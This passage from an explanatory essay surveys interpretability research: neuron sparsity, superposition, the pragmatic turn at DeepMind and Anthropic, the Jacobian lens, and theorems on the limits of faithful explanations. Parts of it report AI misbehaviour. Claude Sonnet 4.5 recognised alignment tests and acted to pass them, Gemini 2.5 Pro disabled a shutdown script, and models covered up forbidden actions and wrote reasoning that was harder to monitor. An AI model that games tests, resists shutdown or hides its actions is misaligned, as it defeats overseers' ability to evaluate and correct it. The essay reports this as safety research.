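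The sparsity result from Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured sparsity in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. Six were mixtures of experts and 17 were dense models, which have no router and use the whole MLP block for every token. The paper measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

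| Family of dense models | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in all four families. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. At ten words each, describing the 286,000 neurons the largest Gemma 3 model needs to process one token would take nearly three million words.

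That is an upper estimate of the difficulty, because it covers everything the model needs to predict text almost as well as before. A particular behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons. But the results do show that larger models need a smaller proportion of their neurons, not a smaller number, and the number matters more to a person who has to read the explanation.

The group also recounted the neurons in the model that Tigges and colleagues had tested. That model has a shared expert that is always on, which the original test left untouched. Including the shared expert's neurons raised the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the 2.9% limit. The original figure somewhat overstated the model's sparsity, but the model is still fairly sparse.

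In two mixture-of-experts models, the group also found that much of the apparent selectivity of neurons inside experts came from how the tokens were sorted. An expert processes only the tokens that the router sends it, so its neurons may respond to a narrow range of text because they never receive anything else. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet checked this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router's choice depends less on which token it is routing.

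### Where a transformer might use superposition

Even if superposition is rare among neurons, it may be common elsewhere in the network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks transformers probably compress features in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Her view applies to well-trained models near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features.

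One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In the pentagon example, the network could remove small errors because only one feature was active. If features stayed in superposition through successive computations, errors would build up. A network could use some of its neurons to correct them, but Linsefors doubts that this would be worthwhile. She also thinks compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. All the blocks in a transformer communicate through it, and it typically has several times fewer dimensions than a single MLP block has neurons.

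Her fourth reason comes from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a network's weights into simple components so that any one input needs only a few of them. In the MLP blocks, VPD found fewer active components than neurons. If the blocks performed more functions than they have neurons, one would expect VPD to find more components than neurons.

A re-examination of another toy model also supports her. That model seemed to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and researchers had taken it as a possible case of computing in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's unexpectedly good performance to an unintended mixing of its inputs. Removing the mixing eliminated the advantage. Elhage and colleagues did show that small networks can compute absolute values in superposition, but whether large models do much computation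 this way is less clear.

If Linsefors is right, Cammarata is right to study neurons directly, but the connections between them will still be hard to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain why in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Features in one layer can affect those in later layers only through the narrow residual stream, where their directions overlap. So even with a perfect list of features, some that never interact on real text can look strongly connected in the weights. The same problem should affect neurons. If the weights show a strong connection from a "Colorado" neuron to a "violin" neuron, we can't tell from them alone whether the model ever uses it. In an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found that many such connections went unused across millions of tokens.

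### Describing neurons and explaining behaviour

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic reactions online but also sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* gives three responses from the MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the outlook for interpretability much. Cammarata says some readers have taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

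Potts's charge of a hunch fits the essay better than it fits the paper by Tigges and colleagues, which has measurements that other people have begun to check. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neurons that someone can describe, whereas Hilton's 0.01% is an estimate of how much of a model's computation anyone can explain, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Most neurons in the modular addition network respond to a and b in waves of a single frequency, so a researcher could describe each of them accurately without realising that the network adds. To explain the network's answers, Nanda and colleagues also had to know how the waves combine and how the output weights turn the result into a score for each answer. No comparable account exists for most of what a large language model does.

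It also matters whether someone describes the inputs that activate a neuron or what the neuron adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards the word "John". It does this in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron didn't mention John. Neurons looked simple when judged by what they add to the output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

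They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher who found them could interpret them. But no single neuron stores the fact, so a researcher can't explain the model's answer by describing neurons one at a time.

Readable neurons should still make explanations easier to find. A researcher who suspects that a model relies on some cue can search a list of descriptions for candidate neurons and switch them off, as someone might do with the units that respond to the smudge in the digit reader. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggests testing whether an explanation adds anything by checking if it predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A description such as "fires on text about Colorado"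 may fail this test when the prompt is plainly about Colorado, but it would be more useful if the neuron fired on a prompt that never mentions the place.

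## The view that tools should serve set tasks without full understanding

Some researchers ask whether a tool solves a stated problem better than simpler methods. This is a stricter test than whether people learn more from the tool than from the prompt. The digit network, for example, recognises 7s by a scanner smudge. If the bank already suspects this, someone can paint over the smudged corner in 1,000 scans and count how many answers change. A sparse autoencoder would have to work better than this method to be worth training. It might if nobody suspected the smudge, because its dictionary could include an item that nobody had thought to look for.

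### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it was disappointed by what such work had achieved, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still approximated internal activity with a significant error that showed no sign of disappearing. Networks also often compensate when a researcher disables one part, which makes ablation experiments hard to interpret. Meanwhile, the newest models had begun to do things worth investigating directly, such as behaving differently during tests.

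The team now starts from a goal for future systems, which it calls a North Star. Since nobody can experiment on future systems, the team chooses a proxy task, which is a measurable problem on a current model, and solving it would be evidence of progress. The team first tries the methods that need the fewest resources and develops new ones only when those fail.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour in the company's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing whichever action would pass them. Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to being tested, then subtracted it while the model ran, a method researchers call steering. The misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%.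 Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

The 8% is hard to interpret because steering might cause some misbehaviour as a side effect. The DeepMind team calls ruling this out a core difficulty. The result also depends on which direction the researchers subtract, since subtracting several of them stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it attempt blackmail. Still, the experiment gave good reason to distrust the 0% rate, which had looked reassuring.

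Sometimes the easiest method doesn't involve examining the network's internals. In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and warned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The DeepMind researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that two incompatible instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time.

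### Negative results for sparse autoencoders

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to reduce the approximation error while using few dictionary items at a time. Its members later decided they had learned little from this, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the tool to be useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, instead tried the practical task of detecting whether a user's request to the language model Gemma 2 9B was harmful.

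The training set contained 4,046 prompts. Some included jailbreaks, wording designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and ways of making innocent requests look harmful that had not appeared in training.

The baseline was a linear probe on the residual stream at layer 20. The researchers scored it by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and above 0.999 on the out-of-distribution ones.

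Smith and colleagues found that a probe using about 20 dictionary items did almost perfectly on new prompts from the same sources as the training prompts, but distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe using one item could not fit even the training prompts. The researchers had expected a probe with only a few items to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

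Part of the reason was that the autoencoder discarded relevant information, and the researchers would have missed nearly all of this loss if they had tested only on familiar kinds of prompts. When they trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's approximation instead of the original activity, the probe's score fell by 0.002 on new prompts from the same sources. On out-of-distribution prompts it fell by 0.048, so the probe ranked about one pair in twenty wrongly instead of fewer than one in a thousand.

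The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because they had helped to clean the data. One dictionary item that separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a linear probe could have learned to look for punctuation. Rudin expects this kind of benefit from models that people can read. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could expose such flaws about as well. They also compared probes over many datasets, including with scarce data or corrupted labels, and sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that newer designs had reduced the approximation error without improving as much on such tasks.

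Sparse autoencoders may still be useful despite these results. The DeepMind team still recommends them for discovering things nobody has thought to look for, but says a labelled dataset usually works better when researchers know what they want to find. It is also unclear from the results why the autoencoders did badly. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do poorly on this task.

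### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how those components interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that a complete account of this kind had proved difficult, and that the team now focuses on safety research that can be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

He gives practical reasons for the change. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If this continues, reading the written reasoning, which explained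 Gemini's behaviour in the shutdown experiment, will work less often, and researchers will have a greater need for tools that read internal activity.

Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. But he says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### How the Jacobian lens works

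One such tool is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It takes a model's activity at an intermediate layer and lists the words that this activity tends to make the model say, now or later.

Consider the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. To get there it has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Let h be the list of numbers in the residual stream for one token at layer ℓ. The researchers read it as follows:

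1. They take an ordinary prompt and calculate how a tiny change to each number in h would change each number in the residual stream at the final layer, both for that token and for every later one. The resulting table of slopes is called a Jacobian.
2. They average these tables over token positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. This gives a single table, J, for layer ℓ.
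3. They multiply the h they want to read by J, which stands in for all the remaining layers.
4. They apply the model's own final step, which turns the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and sort the tokens by score.

In symbols, where norm rescales the list, W is the model's own output table and softmax turns scores into probabilities,

J = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, token t), for t′ ≥ t

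lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

The average separates what the activity represents from how the model uses it in one prompt. Suppose the activity for "spider" raises the score of "8" by 0.9 in ten of 1,000 prompts, all ten about legs, and has no effect on it in the rest. Its average effect on "8" is then only 0.009. If it also raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in every prompt, its average effect on "spider" is 0.3, which is far larger.

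An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies the final step directly to h. This works well in late layers but poorly in early ones, where the network represents things in a different format. Another method, the tuned lens, trains a table for each layer to predict the model's final output. On prompts like the spider one, it tends to show the answer rather than the intermediate step.

### How Anthropic checked it

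A list of plausible words might have nothing to do with how the model reaches its answer, so the researchers tested this by intervening on the model's activity. Each word has a direction in the residual stream. The researchers swapped the strength of the activity along the "spider" direction with its strength along the "ant" direction and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

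They repeated this on 50 questions with a known unstated step, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one of the same type. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before working out the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the swaps worked only because the direction for a concept such as "spider" already contained some of the answer, "8".

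In a further experiment, the researchers built a representation of each unstated concept without using the lens, then split it into a combination of up to 25 of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the word directions fixed.

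This is strong evidence that the lens finds something the model uses in this kind of reasoning, but it doesn't cover everything a model does. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" and asked the model for a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap. The lens displayed "Spanish" in both cases, so its output alone doesn't show whether the model is using a concept for a given task. The basic version also misses concepts that take more than one token to name, and its output is mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

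Outsiders have reached mixed conclusions. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* judges that the lens clearly finds something significant, but is less sure of the paper's comparison with a theory of human consciousness. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* could not reproduce the results on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model than Claude. This failure is a reason to test the lens again on each new model, but it doesn't undermine the experiments on Claude.

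In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) fixed one weakness in the original lens. It gave every token position equal weight when averaging slopes, so positions with very noisy slopes corrupted the average. The revised version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations at each layer, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. It also calculates the slopes with less noise and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than the original, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

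### Failing without warning

Tests like these need cases where researchers already know what the model should be computing. A tool could pass them all and then fail without warning on a new case. The DeepMind team describes a lie detector that works only when a model's reasoning contains something like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the team's change of direction but warns that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely the task is to diverge from the goal it stands for.

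The danger is greater when a tool writes fluent text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so in principle a false sentence would work just as well if the second model had learned what it stood for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that such a tool can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues answer partly by showing that AI agents with the tool beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The researchers also confirmed their findings about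 Claude Opus 4.6 by independent methods.

A more general reply is that every engineering test has this limit. Car makers crash only a few cars at a few speeds, and people still find the tests useful. But engineers also know the mechanics that connect one crash to another. A car at 60 km/h has 44% more energy to absorb than the same car at 50 km/h, so a test at one speed helps engineers predict the result at the other. No comparable rule relates a lie detector's accuracy on one model to its accuracy on another. Sonnet 4.5 also behaved differently when it was being tested, which a crash barrier doesn't do. The reply therefore justifies using tools that have passed tests, but with less confidence than people have in cars. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

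Pragmatists can reduce the problem by treating a tool's positive and negative results differently. If a tool suggests that a model is hiding something, investigators can check by other means, but if it finds nothing, they have learned much less. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". The DeepMind team also advises researchers to look for ways their own proxy tasks could mislead them, and to try their tools on different kinds of data. How much confidence a finite number of such trials can support is partly a statistical question.

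Other critics worry that this approach will leave some science undone. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that asking for results within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The DeepMind team allows for research driven by curiosity, but recommends setting a time limit in advance and then finding a task to validate the findings. Its own target is two weeks, though it says the right length varies by project. Lindsey's team has worked more loosely, sometimes exploring for a month or two without a clear goal and using objective tasks mainly as a final check. This has been productive, though the DeepMind researchers point out that his team has early access to new models, where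 there is more left to discover.

### What pragmatists concede to the sceptics

Pragmatists concede that nobody can currently explain a large model nearly completely, and that people should not rely on interpretability tools alone. Their successes also do not explain why networks generalise. Subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5's activity showed that its test results were misleading, but it did not show how training had produced a model that behaves differently under test, or whether the next model would do the same.

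The DeepMind team does not accept that useful work has to wait for an explanation of why a network succeeds. The sceptics' argument is about such explanations, whereas a company deciding whether to release a model may only need to know that a test result is unreliable. The team also doubts that inherently interpretable models are a practical alternative for the largest systems, because it sees no sign that the techniques for building them will become cheap enough. It does not rule out that full reverse-engineering will eventually work, and it would welcome a complex method from that research, or from singular learning theory, if the method verifiably worked on a task that matters.

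## Whether a short explanation can be faithful

Pragmatists settle for partial explanations because nobody has produced a nearly complete explanation of a large model. Better tools might change that, but several theorems suggest a more basic obstacle, which is that a description much shorter than what it describes usually has to leave something out. How much this matters depends on what gets left out and on whether trained networks resemble the functions in the proofs.

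### Counting functions and explanations

A function that takes 10 bits and outputs yes or no has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, so a full table of its outputs takes 1,024 bits. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions, or about 10³⁰⁸, but only about 2.5 × 10³⁰ explanations of 100 bits or less. In any given language, each explanation can describe at most one function exactly, so fewer than one function in 10²⁷⁷ has an exact explanation that short. Even with 1,000 bits, at most about one function in eight million has one.

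Allowing some mistakes doesn't help much. Suppose an explanation only has to be right on three quarters of the inputs, when guessing would be right on half. For any given explanation, the probability that a randomly chosen function agrees with it that often is at most e^(−128). Multiplying by the number of 100-bit explanations shows that the probability that any of them is right that often is still less than 10⁻²⁵. So for nearly every function, every 100-bit explanation is wrong on more than a quarter of the inputs.

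Rao (2025) uses this method in *The Limits of AI Explainability* but claims the same result for explanations almost as long as the table. That can't be right, because a 768-bit explanation could store three quarters of the table, and guessing the rest would leave errors on only about an eighth of the inputs. The calculation works for explanations of up to about 170 bits.

Some functions are easy to explain, such as "yes if most of the bits are 1". Rao points out that any function with a short program has an equally short perfect explanation. The counting result is about typical functions, and training doesn't pick functions at random.

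### Limits on perfect explanations

Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem applies to every function, typical or not. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. If an explanation g satisfies

K(g) < K(f) − c

where c depends only on the programming language, then g and f give different outputs for at least one input. The proof takes two lines. If g matched f everywhere, the program for g would also compute f. The shortest program for f would then be no longer than the one for g, which contradicts the assumption.

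This theorem follows almost directly from the definition, and it guarantees only one mistake. For the digit network, that could be one image out of 2⁷⁸⁴, perhaps a pattern of static that nobody will ever feed to it. Nobody can work out the minimum length of a perfect explanation, either. The network's 79,510 weights take about 2.5 million bits at 32 bits each, which gives an upper limit on K(f), but no general procedure can find the shortest program. The theorem also can't support Cheng's view that a model's valuable abilities are the ones rules miss, because it doesn't show which inputs the explanation gets wrong.

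Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also take into account how well the model performs. They argue that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The right outputs are complex, even for someone who knows the inputs.
- The model performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

The paper calls an explanation "completely faithful" if one can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as one likes. It assumes only that an interpretable explanation has to be short, without trying to define interpretability.

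For a prompt x and an answer y, let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives y, and let E be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to x. Let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Then, apart from a constant,

−log₂ Q(y|x) + E + 2 log₂(E + 1) ≥ C(y|x)

The first term is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability.

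The proof treats the explanation as part of a compressed file. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities, and a standard coding method then uses them to give each answer y a code of about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The explanation, the code and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

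Suppose the shortest program for an answer has 1,000 bits and the model gives that answer a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰. The explanation then needs at least about 680 bits, or roughly 100 characters of plain text, which is short enough to read easily. The minimum length set by the inequality is never much longer than the answer, because a program can store the answer directly. For the digit network, whose answer is one of ten digits, the minimum is close to zero.

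The limit is more serious if one explanation has to cover many prompts at once. For example, a model might have memorised the telephone numbers of 100,000 people, each with seven random digits. Treated as one long answer, the numbers take about 2.3 million bits, so a completely faithful explanation of the model needs about that many. It would contain 700,000 digits, ten times the record for memorising digits of pi, which Suzuki and Wang use as a measure of human capacity. But "it looks up the person's number" would be a good explanation for most purposes, even though it contains none of the numbers.

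Suzuki and Wang reach a similar conclusion. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and instead explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a particular use. They leave limits on partly faithful explanations to future work.

### What attribution scores leave open

Someone whose loan application fails may only want to know whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined whether feature attribution can answer such questions. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

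- Completeness: the scores of all the features add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a baseline, which is a set of reference inputs.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties. SHAP averages a feature's effect over the different sets of other features that could be held fixed. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input.

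Suppose a model uses only income, in units of $10,000, and the reference applicant has no income. Under model A, the approval score starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 per unit. Under model B, it rises from 0.2 to 0.9 at three units and then falls by 0.1 per unit. An applicant with five units gets 0.7 from both. Completeness makes the attribution 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 in both cases, so she can't tell from the attribution alone whether another $10,000 would raise her score, as under A, or lower it, as under B.

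The general proof works the same way. Linearity reduces the problem to a model that depends on a single feature, and completeness sets that feature's attribution to the model's output at x minus its average output over the baseline. Bending the function outside the region near x can change that average enough to give the attribution any chosen value, while the model's behaviour near x stays the same. The proof requires the baseline to include values outside the range the user is asking about. It also requires the possible models to include functions made of straight pieces that bend where needed, which networks like the digit reader can represent.

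Therefore, no rule for reading the scores is reliably better than guessing. When a rule is used to decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature, its lowest chance of being correct across all rising models and its lowest chance across all falling models add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

That is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the methods can fail often in very simple families of models. One example is the family of curves f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline values average 0, with squares that average 0.6. At x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.4a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

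They then trained and tested ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For features of 20 test examples, they used each explanation method to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They checked the predictions by changing the feature and running the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image results may matter less in practice, because each feature was a single pixel and people rarely ask about one pixel.

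This limit applies to approximate explanations as well as perfect ones, since the user can't even learn the direction of an effect. But it applies to only one kind of tool. The gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the change is small enough, and for larger changes one can run the model on altered inputs. In one of their examples, which assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to catch over 90% of the cases where changing ten features by 5% shifts the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A bank that paints over the smudge on its scans is also testing the model on altered inputs.

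An attribution can also describe a model correctly and still mislead people about the world. Suppose one sensor measures a patient's fever plus the heat of the room, and another measures only the heat of the room. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second sensor gets a large attribution even though its reading has no statistical connection with fever. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists several popular methods that give importance to such variables, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

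### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask more broadly whether seeing an explanation of one prediction lets someone rule out anything about how the model treats other inputs.

The user starts with some background knowledge, which the researchers represent as a class F of functions that the model might be. The prediction at an input x₀ narrows this to F_predict, the functions in F that give the same prediction. The explanation narrows it to F_explain, the functions that also give the same explanation. Now draw a random sample S of n inputs and list every combination of outputs that each set of functions could produce on it. The explanation is informative if

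Pr[ F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ] > 0

In words, there is some chance of drawing a sample for which the explanation rules out a combination of outputs that was possible before.

An explanation that just repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful, but it fails this test because it adds nothing. An explanation can also fail even if it rules out some functions. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, so its output is constant between jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient at x₀ is zero rules out trees that jump exactly at x₀. But moving the jump slightly gives a tree that still fits the explanation and has the same outputs on the sample.

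Suppose a user learns from an explanation that f(2) = 5 and that the slope there is 3. If she also knows that f is a straight line, it must be 3x − 1, so f(4) = 11. If she knows only that f is smooth, f(4) could be anything. For example, a smooth function with f(2) = 5 and f(4) = −100 can be changed within a tiny interval around 2 so that its slope at 2 is 3, while it stays smooth and keeps both values. The same method works for any choice of values at finitely many points other than x = 2.

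Limiting how steep the function can be doesn't solve the problem. If the slope stays between -10 and 10, f(2.5) is between 0 and 10, and the explanation barely narrows that range because the slope can change immediately after x = 2. But if the slope can also change by at most 1 per unit, f(2.5) has to be within 0.125 of 6.5. Ten units from x = 2, the straight-line prediction could still be off by as much as 50.

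Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other common methods, including anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule that covers the input, along with the share of covered cases that get the same decision as the input. A counterfactual is an input that gets the opposite decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the user also knows that |
|---|---|---|
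| Gradient | any smooth function, even with limited steepness | the slope changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is below some limit |
| Anchor that holds in, say, 95% of cases | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is below some limit |
| Counterfactual | a decision tree of any depth, or any smooth function | the tree's depth is below some limit, or the counterfactual is the nearest one |

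An anchor that holds in 100% of cases is informative no matter how deep the tree is, because the user then knows the decision for every input the anchor covers.

The result for SHAP is less obvious, because SHAP uses the model's behaviour far from x₀. The scores depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. If the features are continuous, a random sample almost never includes such an input. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sampled input in its own tiny box and give it any output without changing the SHAP scores. A tree of depth three has only eight boxes, so it can do this for only a few inputs. The negative result holds even for sums of one-feature functions, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly for one applicant but still rules out nothing about the next.

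Suppose a bank gives a rejected applicant a counterfactual explanation, telling her that she would have got the loan with $5,000 more income. It doesn't follow that $6,000 more would also be enough. But if the bank adds that her score would have been 0.3, that any positive score means approval, and that the score never changes by more than 0.1 per $1,000 of income, she knows that any increase of more than $2,000 and less than $8,000 would work. A guarantee that no smaller change would succeed would also help, but the programs that search for counterfactuals usually can't provide one.

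For the complicated classes in the table, any finite number of explanations remains uninformative, because changing the function on a tiny region is enough to satisfy each one. (For anchors, the proof assumes that the rules don't overlap.) Limiting the function's complexity helps, but only if the person who receives the explanation knows the limit. By this standard, a SHAP explanation of a shallow tree is uninformative to someone who thinks the tree could have any depth.

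This standard counts only what the user can rule out with certainty, which seems too strict. If an anchor holds in 95% of the cases it covers, a randomly chosen one of those cases has a 95% chance of getting the same decision, which most people would find informative. Such an anchor still fails the standard because any finite sample might consist entirely of exceptions. Günther and colleagues suggest extending their framework to conclusions that hold with high probability, which would probably weaken some of the negative results.

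The positive results are also weaker than they sound, because an explanation counts as informative if it rules out even one combination of outputs. SHAP is informative for trees of depth 30, but such a tree can have about a billion boxes, and the proof guarantees that SHAP rules something out only once the sample has about a billion inputs. Günther and colleagues accept that an informative explanation may still be useless, and they propose measuring how much information explanations carry. They also think that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging or exploring data, where a wrong guess does little harm. Their results cover tabular data and don't settle the question for language models.

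### Whether trained networks are simple enough

Optimists can reply that random functions are a poor model of trained networks. Nobody could learn a random function from examples, because its outputs on those examples give no information about its outputs on new inputs. A network that generalises must have picked up some regularity, and regularities allow shorter descriptions. Suzuki and Wang concede that their four conditions would no longer conflict if a short program could do the task. They doubt that such a program exists for language, because computers wrote poor text until language models became very large. That is reasonable evidence, but it covers only the programs people have tried.

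Compression bounds partly support the optimists. They show that some networks can be compressed enough to guarantee generalisation, but not that every network that generalises can be compressed. For example, no short file could reproduce the random noise stored in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, although its signal weights alone are enough to predict nearly all its answers on new data. So the optimists' argument works better for approximate explanations of behaviour on familiar data than for perfect explanations of the whole function. It can fail even for approximate explanations. The model that stores telephone numbers may generalise to new ways of asking for them, but no short description could predict the numbers it gives.

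Günther and colleagues' negative theorems don't apply directly to a particular network either, because they assume the function could be arbitrarily complicated. A network with a fixed number of weights, stored at fixed precision, can compute only finitely many functions. But that limit may be too loose to help. Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted random labels on 50,000 images, so knowing only a network's design rules out very little about how it behaves on samples of that size. A bank would need a much tighter limit for its own network, such as a limit on how fast the output can change. Günther and colleagues note that image classifiers trained to withstand small changes to their inputs often have gradients that people can interpret, which fits their theorem, though they leave the connection to future work.

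A file short enough for proving a bound may still be far too long for a person to read. Lotfi and colleagues got their bound for a model with 7 billion weights by storing 2 bits per weight, which makes a file of 14 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading this file would take about three and a half years.

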